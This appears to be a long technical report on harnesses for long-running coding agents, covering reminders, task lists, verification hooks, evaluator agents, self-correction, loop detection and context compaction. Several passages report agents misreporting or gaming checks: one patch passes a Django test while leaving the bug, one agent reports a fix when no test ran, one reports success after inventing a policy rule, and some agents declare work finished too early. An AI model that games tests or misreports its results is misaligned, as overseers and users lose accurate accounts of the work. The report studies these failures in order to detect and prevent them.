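*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) tested reminders in simulated customer service conversations about shopping and flights. The conversations came from τ-bench, a benchmark in which one model plays a customer with a fixed goal and another plays the service agent. The researchers studied the model playing the customer, so their results do not directly concern agents that use tools. They compared conversations without reminders to ones in which they restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7.

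To measure drift, they used GPT-4.1, which had the original goal and the same conversation, as a reference. At each turn t they compared the probabilities that the two models gave to possible next tokens, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D_t = Σ q_t(y) · log( q_t(y) / p_t(y) )

Here q_t(y) is the probability that the tested model gives to token y, p_t(y) is the probability from GPT-4.1, and the sum covers every possible token. The result is zero if the two models' probabilities are identical and rises as they move further apart. OpenAI's o1 model also rated each reply from 1 to 5 for how well it fitted the customer's goal, character and situation.

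| Model playing the customer | Divergence without and with reminders | Rating without and with reminders |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 5.83 and 5.39 (down 7%) | 2.84 and 3.30 (up 16%) |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 and 6.38 (down 6%) | 2.86 and 3.38 (up 18%) |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 6.88 and 6.07 (down 12%) | 2.69 and 3.42 (up 27%) |

The ratings improved more than the divergence did. This is not surprising, since the reminder restated the goal and the ratings partly measured whether the reply served it. Two of the three models got slightly worse with reminders on a third measure, how similar their replies were in meaning to the reference.

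The researchers also argue that drift settles at a stable level and that reminders lower this level. They fitted a straight line, ΔD_t = a + b·D_t, where ΔD_t is the change in divergence from one turn to the next, and estimated the stable level as the divergence at which this change is zero, −a/b. With reminders, the estimated level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for LLaMA 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for LLaMA 3.1 70B.

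They interpret a negative slope b as a force pulling the model back toward its goal. But for LLaMA 3.1 70B the slope was close to −1 with and without reminders, and random variation around a fixed average would also produce that slope. The result is consistent with drift that does not build up, but is weak evidence that anything pulls the model back. The conversations were also too short to test the fading that Bui saw after 15 or more tool calls.

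Saha's 2026 trial is closer to ordinary agent work. Claude Sonnet 5 added a feature to a large software project three times, each with the same four notes in storage. In two runs, the harness delivered the notes automatically. In the third, mentioned earlier, the agent never looked them up.

| Run | Turns | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic delivery, first run | 95 | $5.22 |
| Automatic delivery, second run | 102 | $6.09 |
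| Notes available but not delivered | 114 | $6.23 |

All three runs passed the tests, so the trial could not show any gain in correctness. The savings are encouraging, but Saha estimates that measuring the percentage saved reliably would take 15 to 20 runs of each kind.

In the larger 2026 study of users who change their minds, a list of current requirements also raised scores, though the study tested conversations rather than long agent runs. These studies suggest that reminders can help when they supply the right information at the right time. They provide little evidence about how much a generic reminder, such as "stay focused on the task", helps a recent model.

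### How reminders go wrong

Bui found that models learn to ignore a reminder that appears on every turn, so repeating it makes them less likely to comply. Reminders can also interfere with other things the model is tracking, as the earlier experiment with a counter showed. Pydantic offers a way to send fewer reminders by having a second model review the run at intervals and add a message only if the agent has gone off course. This saves space in the agent's context but requires extra model calls.

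A reminder can also be out of date. Vectara fills in customer details once, at the start of a session, so a reminder may still describe the old subscription after the customer upgrades. Pydantic's pointer to the first request could likewise send the agent back to an outdated version if the user has revised the request during the run. In Saha's trial, an agent's own edits made one of its notes obsolete. The harness flagged the note as possibly stale, and the agent replaced it.

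A reminder that seems to contradict the user may not work, even when sent as a system message. Anthropic trains Claude to resist instructions that appear to work against the user, and advises developers to state what has changed instead of giving an order. For example, "the user has sent a new request", followed by the request, is more likely to work than "ignore what the user said before".

An agent can also follow a reminder too rigidly. Anthropic encountered this problem with the task list in Claude Code.

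### The task list in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) explains that when Claude Code launched, the model needed a to-do list to stay on track. Anthropic gave it the TodoWrite tool, which let it write a list at the start, check off items as it worked, and show the list to the user. Each update replaced the whole list. Claude still often forgot what it had to do, so Anthropic had the harness remind it of its goal every five turns.

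The list limited later models. When the harness reminded them of it, they treated it as fixed, even when they should have changed the plan. Claude Opus 4.5 was also much better at using subagents (helper agents that take on part of a job), which couldn't coordinate well through a single to-do list.

Anthropic therefore replaced TodoWrite with a set of Task tools. According to the Chinese-language blog post *对Claude Code移除TodoWrite 并引入TaskCreate机制的思考*, the Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar announced the change on January 23, 2026. The new tools create, update, list and retrieve individual tasks. One task can depend on another, subagents can share updates, and the model can change or delete tasks as the plan develops. These tools are easy to confuse with an older Claude Code tool called Task, which launches subagents. The new tools became the default in version 2.1.142, according to *Todo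 リスト*, a Japanese page of Anthropic's documentation.

Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.233 Major Update* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic turned off TodoWrite and the Task tools by default for Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models. During long jobs, Claude now explains its plan to users of those models in ordinary sentences instead of showing a checklist. According to Anthropic's current documentation, newer models keep track of work with many steps without a written list. The tools are still on by default for Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models.

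This is one of the clearest examples of a correction that stayed in place after models stopped needing it. Anthropic added a to-do list because the model lost track, added reminders when the list was not enough, and then found that the reminders held back better models. But Anthropic has published no figures for any of these steps, and does not mention trying a reminder that invited the model to revise the list, which might have solved the rigidity with less work.

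The list also showed people how far the agent had got, a use that better models do not replace. Anthropic still lets developers turn the tools back on, and recommends this for applications that log task activity or display progress.

OPENDEV still used a task list and reminders about open tasks in March 2026. It lets users choose models from several companies, and some of those models may still need the list and reminders. Anthropic notes that deciding which tools to keep is easier when a harness supports only a few models with similar abilities.

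## Checking the work before the agent stops

An agent reminded to test its work may still test it badly or not at all, so a check examines the work directly. The cheapest checks read the code after each edit and don't call a model. The most expensive checks have a second agent try out the finished product, which can take several minutes and cost a few dollars each time.

### Syntax and type checks after an edit

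A compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. A type checker finds mismatches, such as text passed to a function that expects a number. A model can ask to run these tools, but some harnesses run them automatically. *openJiuwen* (2026) describes a harness in which a language server, the program that underlines errors in a code editor, checks the code after relevant edits. The harness ranks the errors, removes duplicates and limits how many it shows the model, so that one bad edit doesn't fill the context with error messages.

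These checks remove many simple errors. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026), giving models a compiler reduced the number of faulty programs from 948 to 334. Syntax errors fell by about 75%, and uses of undefined names fell by 87%.

However, code that compiles can still be wrong. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) measured how often models that saw a compilation error went on to produce code that passed every test. For six of the ten error types, they did so in only 12 to 15% of cases.

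Stronger models also make fewer of the mistakes that a compiler can catch. In *LintEval* (2026), models had to clean up code that an automatic checker had flagged. Broken builds accounted for 41% of failures for Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a very small model, but only 10.5% for GPT-5.4-mini.

Outside programming, the software may give no signal when the work is wrong. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), a coding agent worked on tasks in business management software. A wrong field name produced an error, but a breach of company policy usually did not, and the agent almost always reported success. In one run, it invented a rule that damaged LED boards belong in the fridge and wrote working code to follow it.

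### Tests

Tests run the program and compare what it does with what it should do, so they can catch wrong behavior in code that compiles. They miss anything nobody wrote a test for, and they can pass for the wrong reason.

In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) traced one such pass in Django, a web framework. Programs often hold output briefly before sending it, and "flushing" sends it immediately. The task was to make a flush command work on one of Django's output objects. The model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, left that command broken and instead made every write trigger a flush. The official test wrote some text, gave the flush command, wrote more text, and then checked only whether any flush had happened. The writes had triggered flushes, so the test passed. The patch also broke writing to outputs that have no flush function, which had worked before.

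In another of Gao's cases, the agent's edit broke a function that the test runner needed in order to start, so neither of the two requested tests ran. The agent still reported a fix. A harness should therefore require a recorded pass for the final version of the code, because tests that never run also produce no failures.

Agents can also write their own tests, though this may do little for their success rate. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied six models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the tasks and wrote new test files in 2.4%. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote test files in 97.6%. The researchers then changed the prompts of four models to encourage or discourage new test files.

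| Model | New instruction | Tasks solved, before and after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 and 359 | Up 9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 and 366 | Down 4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Do not write tests | 317 and 304 | Down 49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Do not write tests | 300 and 291 | Down 33% |

None of the differences in tasks solved was statistically significant, although Kimi's result is compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points. The experiment does not show that testing is useless, because agents that wrote no new test files could still run the project's existing tests or try a line of code. An agent that has misunderstood a task is likely to write tests with the same misunderstanding, and these will pass, so tests that someone else wrote or that existed before the agent started are better evidence that the work is correct.

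### A hook when the agent tries to finish

A hook is code that the harness runs automatically at a fixed point, such as when the agent tries to finish. It can send the agent back to compare its result with the original task, much as OPENDEV's reminder sends the agent back to open tasks. This requires at least one more model call, plus any tests the agent runs. The check can catch skipped tests and forgotten requirements, but the same model still decides what to check and how to interpret the result.

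*Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) describes an experiment with such a hook at LangChain, which makes software for building agents. The team changed only the harness and kept the same model, GPT-5.2-Codex. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks in areas such as debugging, machine learning and biology, the agent's score rose from 52.8% to 66.5%. This moved it from just outside the top 30 on the public leaderboard into the top five.

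The team used agents to read the traces and look for causes of failure. Most often, the agent wrote a solution, reread its own code, decided that it looked fine and stopped. The team made these changes:

- The system prompt told the agent to plan, build, verify and fix, and to compare the results with the request instead of with its own code.
- A hook sent the agent back to the task description when it tried to finish.
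- At the start of each task, the harness listed the nearby folders and the available tools.
- The prompt said that automated tests would grade the work, and told the agent to follow file paths exactly and consider unusual inputs.
- The harness warned the agent when time was running short.
- A loop detector suggested reconsidering the approach after repeated edits to the same file.
- The model used its highest reasoning setting to plan and verify, and the next one down for the work in between.

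The team published no test that removed one change at a time, so it is unclear how much the hook contributed. Some of the gain may have come from the list of folders and the time warnings, which enable the agent rather than correct it.

The reasoning setting also had a large effect. The agent scored 53.9% when it used the highest setting throughout, because it kept running out of time, and 63.6% with the next setting down. Trivedy does not give the setting for the original 52.8%, so a change of setting could account for part of the rise. The agent scored 66.5% with the mixed setting, but the 2.9-point lead over the second-highest setting could easily be chance, since the standard error of a score near 60% on 89 tasks is about 5 points (the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 89).

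The team also tuned the harness on the tasks it used for the final score. Trivedy warns that changes fitted too closely to one task can make others worse, but reports no results on tasks that weren't used for tuning. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.6% with an earlier version of the harness that had not been similarly tuned for Claude. There is no score for Claude in the original harness, so we can't tell whether the changes helped it.

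Experiments that isolate a single check have found smaller effects. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), a module that required evidence for the agent's answer added 2.8 points on each of two benchmarks. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) removed an instruction to verify after each action. The score fell, but the researchers ran each version only once and could not trace the lost points to a missing check.

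More recent agents nearly always check their work in some way. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on a later version of Terminal-Bench, in a simple harness that did not tell them to verify. After producing a complete solution, the models checked it 99.5% of the time. This is compatible with what LangChain saw, because Luo's team counted even a look at the finished file as a check. For these models, a hook that only tells them to check their work may add little. A useful hook would need to prompt a better check than the one they already do.

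### Why a reviewer approves bad work

The harness can also give the review to a separate agent, but that alone does not make the review strict. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent, using the same model, then read each patch and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Patches that were correct |
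|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Favoritism does not explain the gap. GPT-5.2-Codex rated patches from its own model 23 points higher than other patches, but Gemini preferred GPT's patches to its own, and the reviewers were overconfident in both cases. The paper suggests that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer, which then looks for signs that the code works. Agents that saw only the task, before anyone had written a patch, were slightly better at predicting which attempts would succeed, although the differences could be due to chance.

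Asking reviewers to find bugs made them less likely to overrate failing patches. With the standard prompt, reviewers gave 72% of the failing patches at least a 70% chance of being correct. With the bug-finding prompt, this fell to 45%, while the cost of a review rose from $0.23 to $0.52. In one case, the standard reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-finding reviewer found that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave the fix a 25% chance.

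With GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the new prompt lowered the estimates for good and bad patches by about the same amount. This made the reviewer more cautious but no better at telling good patches from bad ones. These reviewers could read the code but not run it, so they had less evidence than an evaluator that uses the product.

### Anthropic's evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic described an evaluator that could open a web application in a browser, click through it and take screenshots. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* names Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineering lead, as the evaluator's designer. Rajasekaran found it much easier to make a separate evaluator skeptical than to make the agent that builds the application critical of its own work.

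He began with website design, where no test can settle whether a page is good. He had the evaluator grade each design on four criteria, rather than asking whether it was beautiful: design quality, originality, craft and functionality. He gave the first two more weight because Claude already did well on craft and functionality but tended to produce bland pages. He also gave the evaluator examples with detailed scores, so that its grading would be consistent and closer to his own judgment.

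The building agent also received the criteria, and its first attempts, made before the evaluator gave any feedback, were better than those made without the criteria. Some of the improvement therefore came from better instructions. A phrase in the criteria about "museum quality" also had the side effect of making the designs look more alike.

For complete applications, Rajasekaran adapted the criteria to cover product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. A stage failed if the work fell below the minimum score on any criterion, and the builder then received a list of faults. Before each stage, the builder proposed what it would make and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until the two agreed. One stage had 27 verification criteria for a level editor alone.

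The evaluator worked poorly at first. It found real defects but dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It also tested only the obvious features. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for decisions he disagreed with and rewrote its prompt. After several rounds, he considered its grading reasonable, but it still missed small layout problems and bugs in features it had not tested thoroughly.

Separate contexts may also help when there are several reviewers. *VeriHarness* (2026) uses one investigation to settle points where candidate answers disagree and another to challenge points where they agree. Running both in a single context lowered scores on all five of its benchmarks.

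### The game-maker comparison

Rajasekaran gave a single agent and the full harness, both using Claude Opus 4.5, the same one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. The time and cost figures come from *Harness design for long-running application development*, Anthropic's account of the work.

| | Single agent | Full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
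| Playing the game | Characters appeared but did not respond to input | The character moved, but overlapped a platform and could not get past a wall |

The harness took 18 times as long and cost 22 times as much. Its evaluator found faults that are easy to miss when reading the code. For example, a tool for filling rectangles placed tiles only where the user started and stopped dragging.

The harness's game was clearly better, but the comparison does not show how much the evaluator contributed. The harness also had a planning agent, which expanded the request into 16 features over ten stages. Each system ran only once, the person who judged the results had built the harness, and the single agent had far less money to spend. A better test would give the single agent $200 as well, perhaps for repeated attempts, and have someone else judge the games without knowing which system made them.

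In a later run, which built the music program mentioned earlier, three passes by the evaluator took 25 minutes and cost $10.39 out of a total of about $125. The two rounds of building that followed its feedback cost $42.77. In the second pass, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off but captured no sound. It could not judge the music, because Claude cannot hear.

### When a check does more harm than good

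A check can reject correct work, and the agent may then break that work while trying to fix it. Adding more tests can make these false rejections more common. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that writes verifiers for agents' tasks. With the part that turns evidence and rules into verdicts removed, the verifier ran more separate tests and rejected more correct work on a customer service benchmark. Its score for agreement with the correct verdicts fell from 0.787 to 0.250, below the 0.563 of an ordinary coding agent.

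The net gain from a check, as a share of all tasks, is:

net gain = p·c·r − (1 − p)·f·b

- p is the share of tasks that the agent gets wrong before the check.
- c is the share of those failures that the check catches.
- r is the share of caught failures that the agent then repairs.
- f is the share of correct results that the check wrongly rejects.
- b is the chance that the agent breaks a correct result after a false alarm.

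The first half of the formula counts failures that become successes, and the second counts successes that become failures. The following example uses the invented values c = 0.5, r = 0.6, f = 0.1 and b = 0.2.

| Per 1,000 tasks | Agent fails 40% of the time | Agent fails 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Failures repaired | 120 | 15 |
| Correct results broken | 12 | 19 |
| Net change | +108 (10.8 points) | −4 (−0.4 points) |

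With these values, the check stops being useful once the failure rate falls below 6.25%. An unchanged check can therefore become harmful when the model improves.

The calculation assumes one check per task and weights a repaired failure and a broken success equally. It leaves out money and time. It also assumes that c, r, f and b stay the same as the model improves, which is unlikely. The remaining failures may be harder to notice, but a stronger model may be better at repairing the ones it notices.

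Luo and colleagues found this pattern. They used three models to locate the first complete solution in each trace, recreated the agent's work up to that point, and ran the official grader on it. This let them compare the result of the agent's own first check with the grader's result. The table shows four of their ten models.

| Model | First solution wrong (p) | Errors caught (c) | Caught errors repaired (r) | Correct solutions that did not get a clear pass |
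|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88% | 70% | 24% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68% | 63% | 55% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51% | 58% | 71% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 50% | 75% | 8% |

The last column is an upper limit for f, because it includes checks with no usable result. The study does not report b for these first checks.

The two strongest models in the table caught a smaller share of their errors but repaired far more of those they caught. Across all ten models, only about half of the solutions that passed the agent's own check were correct. A pass is therefore weak evidence that a solution is correct, though agents' error reports were usually justified.

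For GPT-5.5, the first half of the formula gives a gain of about 19 points, but its score rose by 29 points, from 49% to 79%, between the first solution and the last. Agents can keep testing after the first check, so they probably found some errors that the first check missed.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

A compiler, a test or a browser gives the model new evidence, whereas in "intrinsic" self-correction the model only rereads its answer and decides whether to change it. Huang and colleagues (2023) found that models often failed to improve their reasoning this way. Kamoi and colleagues (2024) argued that many reports of successful self-correction depended on impractical methods or unfair comparisons. Some experiments had used the correct answers to guide the revision.

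Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, got better results with five more recent models, especially where answers were easy to check. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. These are hard to find but easy to check by substituting them into the formula. A second look removed 66% of the errors on average and turned right answers into wrong ones in at most 2.1% of cases. On difficult reasoning and knowledge questions, it turned right answers into wrong ones in up to 13.25% of cases.

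The strongest models gained little from revising their answers. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 80.9% to 82.3% on one set of reasoning problems, perhaps because it already corrected itself while working out its first answer. Models can also revise out of habit, whether or not the answer needs it. In a word-guessing game, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse.

Results for open models are more mixed. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 of them on reading, arithmetic and questions about cause and effect. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. The recovery rate it measures corresponds to c·r in the formula above, and the harm rate corresponds to f·b.

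A strong model can lose accuracy by revising its answers, as Phi-4-reasoning-plus did on 1,319 arithmetic problems. It first got 1,220 right and 99 wrong. Revision fixed 27 of the wrong answers (27%) but broke 31 of the right ones (2.5%), leaving four fewer correct answers. This happened even though the model fixed wrong answers at more than ten times the rate it broke right ones. Many of its attempts hit a limit on reasoning length, so the result may differ with a higher limit.

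Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, rose from 17% to 43% on the same problems. Some such gains may have little to do with reasoning. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) found that small and mid-size models can appear to correct themselves when they have only rewritten an answer in a format the grader can read.

Repeating the process can also introduce errors. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models that judged and revised their own reasoning corrected 10.8% of wrong answers and made 3.9% of right ones wrong. The models became much worse at recognizing correct answers over successive rounds, so a harness that uses this method should limit the number of rounds.

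Stronger models seem to benefit more from checking their work when they have outside evidence. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) compared three older models without such evidence. The most accurate fixed 17% of its errors, while the other two fixed 27% and 29%. In Luo's study, where agents could run commands, the stronger model had the higher recovery rate. Multiplying c by r gives about 37% for GPT-5.5 and 16% for Qwen3.5-9B.

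Feedback from a person helps both weak and strong models, but weak ones gain more. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a small model fixed 26% of flawed responses without this feedback and 53% with it, while a large model fixed 70% without it and 89% with it.

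## Recovering from errors, loops and a full context window

After a check finds a problem, the agent still has to recover from it. The harness can help by retrying a failed call, suggesting another approach, restoring an earlier version of the work or starting a new session. Some of these steps correct a weakness of the model, while others deal with outages and full context windows, which would affect a flawless model too.

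### Failed tool calls

The best response to a failed call depends on its cause. Heule and Katz name the main classes of error that Cursor expects. InvalidArguments and UnexpectedEnvironment cover the model's own mistakes and contradictions in its context, and ProviderError covers outages at outside suppliers, such as a web search service. Timeout, UserAborted and a few others account for most of the rest. They don't prescribe a response to each class, but the causes suggest these:

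| Error | Example | First response | If it keeps happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvalidArguments | The text that the model wants to replace is not in the file | Return the error with the closest matching lines | Improve the tool's description or format |
| UnexpectedEnvironment | A file has moved | Return the error with the current list of files | Let the agent investigate, or ask the user |
| ProviderError | The search service is down | Retry after a pause, then after longer ones | Tell the model that the tool is unavailable |
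| Timeout | A search of a huge codebase takes too long | Suggest a narrower search | Have an engineer check the tool |
| UserAborted | The user cancels a command | Do not retry | Wait for the user |
| Unknown | The tool crashes with an unfamiliar message | Tell the model that the call failed, and alert an engineer | Turn the tool off until someone fixes it |

Automatic retries suit outages and some timeouts, but not invalid requests, which will produce the same error if repeated unchanged. After a timeout, the action may still have gone through. If a request to send a payment times out, for example, the harness should check whether the payment exists before trying again.

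A bare error message from the harness may not lead the model to the cause. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes a case in which two local servers tried to use the same port. Ending one process would have solved the problem, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a complicated script to work around it. An error message that named the process using the port might have led to the simpler fix.

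A quick fix can also do damage if the diagnosis is wrong. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* suggests telling the model to check that the evidence supports the specific action before it restarts or deletes anything or changes settings, because an error that looks familiar may have a different cause.

Even after the agent recovers, the error stays in its context. Heule and Katz report that these old errors waste tokens and worsen the model's later decisions, which fits the earlier experiment with planted errors. They call this "context rot", the term Anthropic uses for the effect of length alone.

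When the harness shortens the conversation, it can replace a long series of failures with one line on what the agent tried and why it failed. This is better than deleting each error as soon as the agent recovers, because that breaks the prompt cache and the agent may need to know what it has already tried.

Preventing errors avoids the problem. In a concentrated effort, Cursor cut unexpected tool errors about tenfold and brought every tool to at least 99% reliability, and many to 99.9%. If failures are independent, an agent that makes 100 calls has a 63% chance of at least one failure at 99% reliability, but only about 10% at 99.9%.

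Cursor's alerts are stricter for unknown errors. It sends an alert whenever a tool's rate of unknown errors passes a fixed limit, but it compares expected errors with the baselines described earlier. If one model normally gets 2% of its edits wrong and another gets 5% wrong, a 5% rate is a warning sign only for the first. Cursor also runs an agent every week that searches the logs for new or growing problems and files a ticket for each. Heule and Katz acknowledge that error rates don't directly measure whether the agent did a good job, and they don't report how much the tenfold cut improved the finished work.

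Sometimes the whole environment fails. Anthropic first built its hosted agent service with the harness, the session log and the agent's workspace in one container, an isolated environment on a server. If the container failed, the session was lost. Engineers also had trouble finding the cause, because a harness bug, a network fault and a failed container all looked the same from outside.

Anthropic then separated the parts. If the workspace fails, the harness reports it to Claude as a failed tool call. If Claude retries, the harness can build a new workspace from a standard recipe. If the harness crashes, a new copy reads the log and continues from the last recorded event. Better models will still need this kind of recovery.

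### Loops

An agent can also get stuck even when no single call is at fault. In some of LangChain's traces, the agent made ten or more small variations on the same broken approach, which Trivedy calls a "doom loop". LangChain's loop detector uses a hook to count the edits to each file and suggests a change of approach once a file reaches a set number.

Counting edits to each file is a crude way to detect loops. An agent may have good reason to edit a large file 20 times, and a loop spread over several files may never reach the limit for any of them. A command that keeps failing with the same error is stronger evidence of a loop, especially if no new tests have passed in the meantime.

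The agent may ignore the suggestion and, as Trivedy notes, continue with the same approach if it thinks the approach is correct. A count of edits doesn't show that the approach is wrong. The context is also full of earlier versions of the same idea, which may lead the model to produce another. A more useful message would describe the pattern: "Your last four edits changed the date format, and the same test failed each time. Name another possible cause and test it before you edit again."

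If that fails too, the harness can restore an earlier version and start a new session, or stop and report the problem. The thresholds in the procedure below are illustrative.

1. After every tool call, record the command or file, any error, and which of the original tests pass.
2. Send a message listing the failed attempts if the same command has failed three times with the same error, or if the agent has edited one file eight times without getting another test to pass.
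3. If the same failure occurs three more times, save the current work, restore the version that passed the most tests, and start a new session with a short account of what failed.
4. If the new session meets the same failure three times, stop. Give the user the best version, the error and the list of attempts.
5. Set the counts back to zero whenever another original test passes.
6. Stop in any case after 300 tool calls or $20.

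Only the original tests can reset the counts, because an agent could otherwise reset them by writing an easy test of its own. A developer can set the thresholds from past traces. For example, if 95% of successful runs never edited one file more than seven times, a threshold of eight will rarely interrupt a run that is going well. The threshold for restarting should be higher than the one for sending a message, because a needless message does little harm but a restart can throw away good work.

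An overall limit is essential when the harness makes the agent loop on purpose. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026) describes the "Ralph Wiggum" technique, which Geoffrey Huntley introduced in July 2025. It gives a coding agent the same prompt repeatedly, with a new session for each task. A Claude Code plugin based on it keeps a single session and uses a hook to send the agent back to work when it tries to stop. The loop ends when the agent declares the task complete or reaches a maximum number of rounds. Without that maximum, an agent with an impossible task could continue indefinitely.

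Some work produces no errors to count. In Anthropic's website design experiments, Rajasekaran told the building agent to refine the design if the evaluator's scores were improving, and otherwise switch to a different style. For a Dutch art museum, the agent had a polished but predictable dark page by the ninth round. In the tenth, it replaced this with a 3D gallery that had paintings on the walls and doorways between rooms. Anthropic reports that scores generally rose over the rounds, but Rajasekaran often preferred a middle version to the last one. A harness that works this way should therefore save every version.

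Newer models may need less help to change direction. Prabaker and Wilson report that in Anthropic's later experiments with Claude Opus 4.6, agents would discard substantial work when their scores stopped improving, so the team had little need for a special mechanism to redirect them. Those agents learned that they were stuck from an evaluator, which an agent working alone would lack. Trivedy also expects loop detectors to become unnecessary as models improve. A spending limit would still be useful because it protects the user's money however capable the model is.

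### Making room in the context window

A long run can fill the context window even if nothing goes wrong. The simplest remedy is to delete old tool results, such as the text of web pages the agent has finished with. Anthropic reports that this improved performance by 29% on its own set of search tasks, and by 39% when the agent could also save notes outside its context. In a separate 100-turn web search test, deleting old results cut token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks that would otherwise have run out of context.

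Deleting results may not free enough space, and the harness then has two main options. Compaction replaces the earlier conversation with a summary:

1. The harness detects that the conversation is close to a set limit.
2. It asks a model to summarize the conversation so far.
3. It puts the summary in place of the old messages, sometimes keeping the most recent ones.
4. The same run continues.

A context reset starts again with a new agent:

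1. The agent saves its work and writes a handover file.
2. The harness ends the session and clears the context.
3. It starts a new agent with the standing instructions and tells it to read the file.
4. The new agent checks that the project still works, then takes up the next task.

| | Compaction | Context reset |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent starts with | The system prompt, a summary and perhaps some recent messages | The system prompt and whatever it reads from files |
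| Main risk | The summary leaves out or distorts a detail | The handover leaves out a detail, or the new agent does not read it |
| Extra work | Writing a summary | Writing a handover, restarting, and reading files again |
| Continuity | The run continues with little interruption | The new agent has to find its bearings |

Summaries lose information, as Saha's test showed, and Prabaker and Wilson warn that they can also drift from the facts. A more expensive summarizer may not help much, since Cursor tried one and found a negligible difference in the quality of the agent's work.

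The harness can let the agent recover lost context by keeping the full record outside the context window. Anthropic's hosted service stores the session log this way, and the agent can look up the events that led to a particular moment. This works only if the agent realizes that something is missing.

Compacting early to save money can cost more than it saves. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* lists a price of $0.25 per million tokens for reading cached text with that model, 2.5% of the normal input price. Reading a cached history of 200,000 tokens therefore costs 5 cents per request. Compacting it to 10,000 tokens would save a little under 5 cents per request, or nearly $5 over 100 requests, before the cost of writing the summary. If compaction loses a requirement, the repeated work could easily cost more than that, so Anthropic advises developers to try compacting later.

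### What a handover file must hold

A model can write inadequate handover notes when left to decide what to include. Cognition found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote notes to itself without being asked, especially near the end of its context window. The company hoped these notes could replace some of its own memory software. But the model sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and performance fell when Cognition relied on the notes alone. In some cases, the agent spent more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem.

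Anthropic's guide for Fable 5.1 lists six things that a compaction summary should preserve. A handover file needs the same information. The examples below come from an invented job, adding a spreadsheet export to an accounting program.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Problems, and how the agent dealt with them | Dates appeared in the wrong order until the export used the customer's regional settings |
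| Approaches it considered or tried, and why it dropped them | Building the whole file in memory crashed at 200,000 rows |
| Requests, decisions and limits, stated exactly | "Do not change the invoices table" |
| The current state of the work | Invoice export works, and 14 of 17 tests pass |
| What is still open | Credit notes, and the three failing tests |
| Details that would be hard to reconstruct | The sample file is samples/q3.csv, and the release is on March 14 |

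The guide advises keeping the user's words nearly intact and condensing the model's explanations much more. Saving the original request in a separate file is safer still, because later agents can then read it directly instead of relying on a summary.

A new agent also needs to know how to start the program and run its tests. Prabaker and Wilson recommend two documents. The first is a dated log of what the agent tried, which bugs the evaluator found, and whether the fixes worked. The second describes the project and its files in general terms, and agents update it as the project changes. Keeping them separate makes sense because a new agent needs the whole description but often only the latest part of the log.

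### Anthropic's harness of November 2025

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) shows how these files work together over many sessions. Anthropic had found that compaction alone was not enough for large projects. Given only a general request to build a copy of claude.ai, even Claude Opus 4.5 fell short of production quality.

The agent failed in two ways. Early in a project, it tried to build everything at once and ran out of context partway through a feature. In the next session, it had to guess what had happened and spend much of its time getting the basic program working again. Later in a project, the agent would start a new session, see that much of the work existed, and declare the job done too early.

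Anthropic's solution began with an initializer agent, which ran only in the first session. It created four things:

- a script, init.sh, to set up and start the program
- a progress file, claude-progress.txt, where each agent logs what it has done
- a first commit in Git, the version control system, so that later agents could see every change
- a list of the features that the finished program must have

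For the claude.ai copy, the list contained more than 200 features. Each entry had a short description, steps for testing the feature, and a pass/fail field. For example, the steps for the "New Chat" button included clicking it and checking that the new conversation appeared in the sidebar. Every feature started marked as failing, so a later agent couldn't mistake a half-built program for a finished one.

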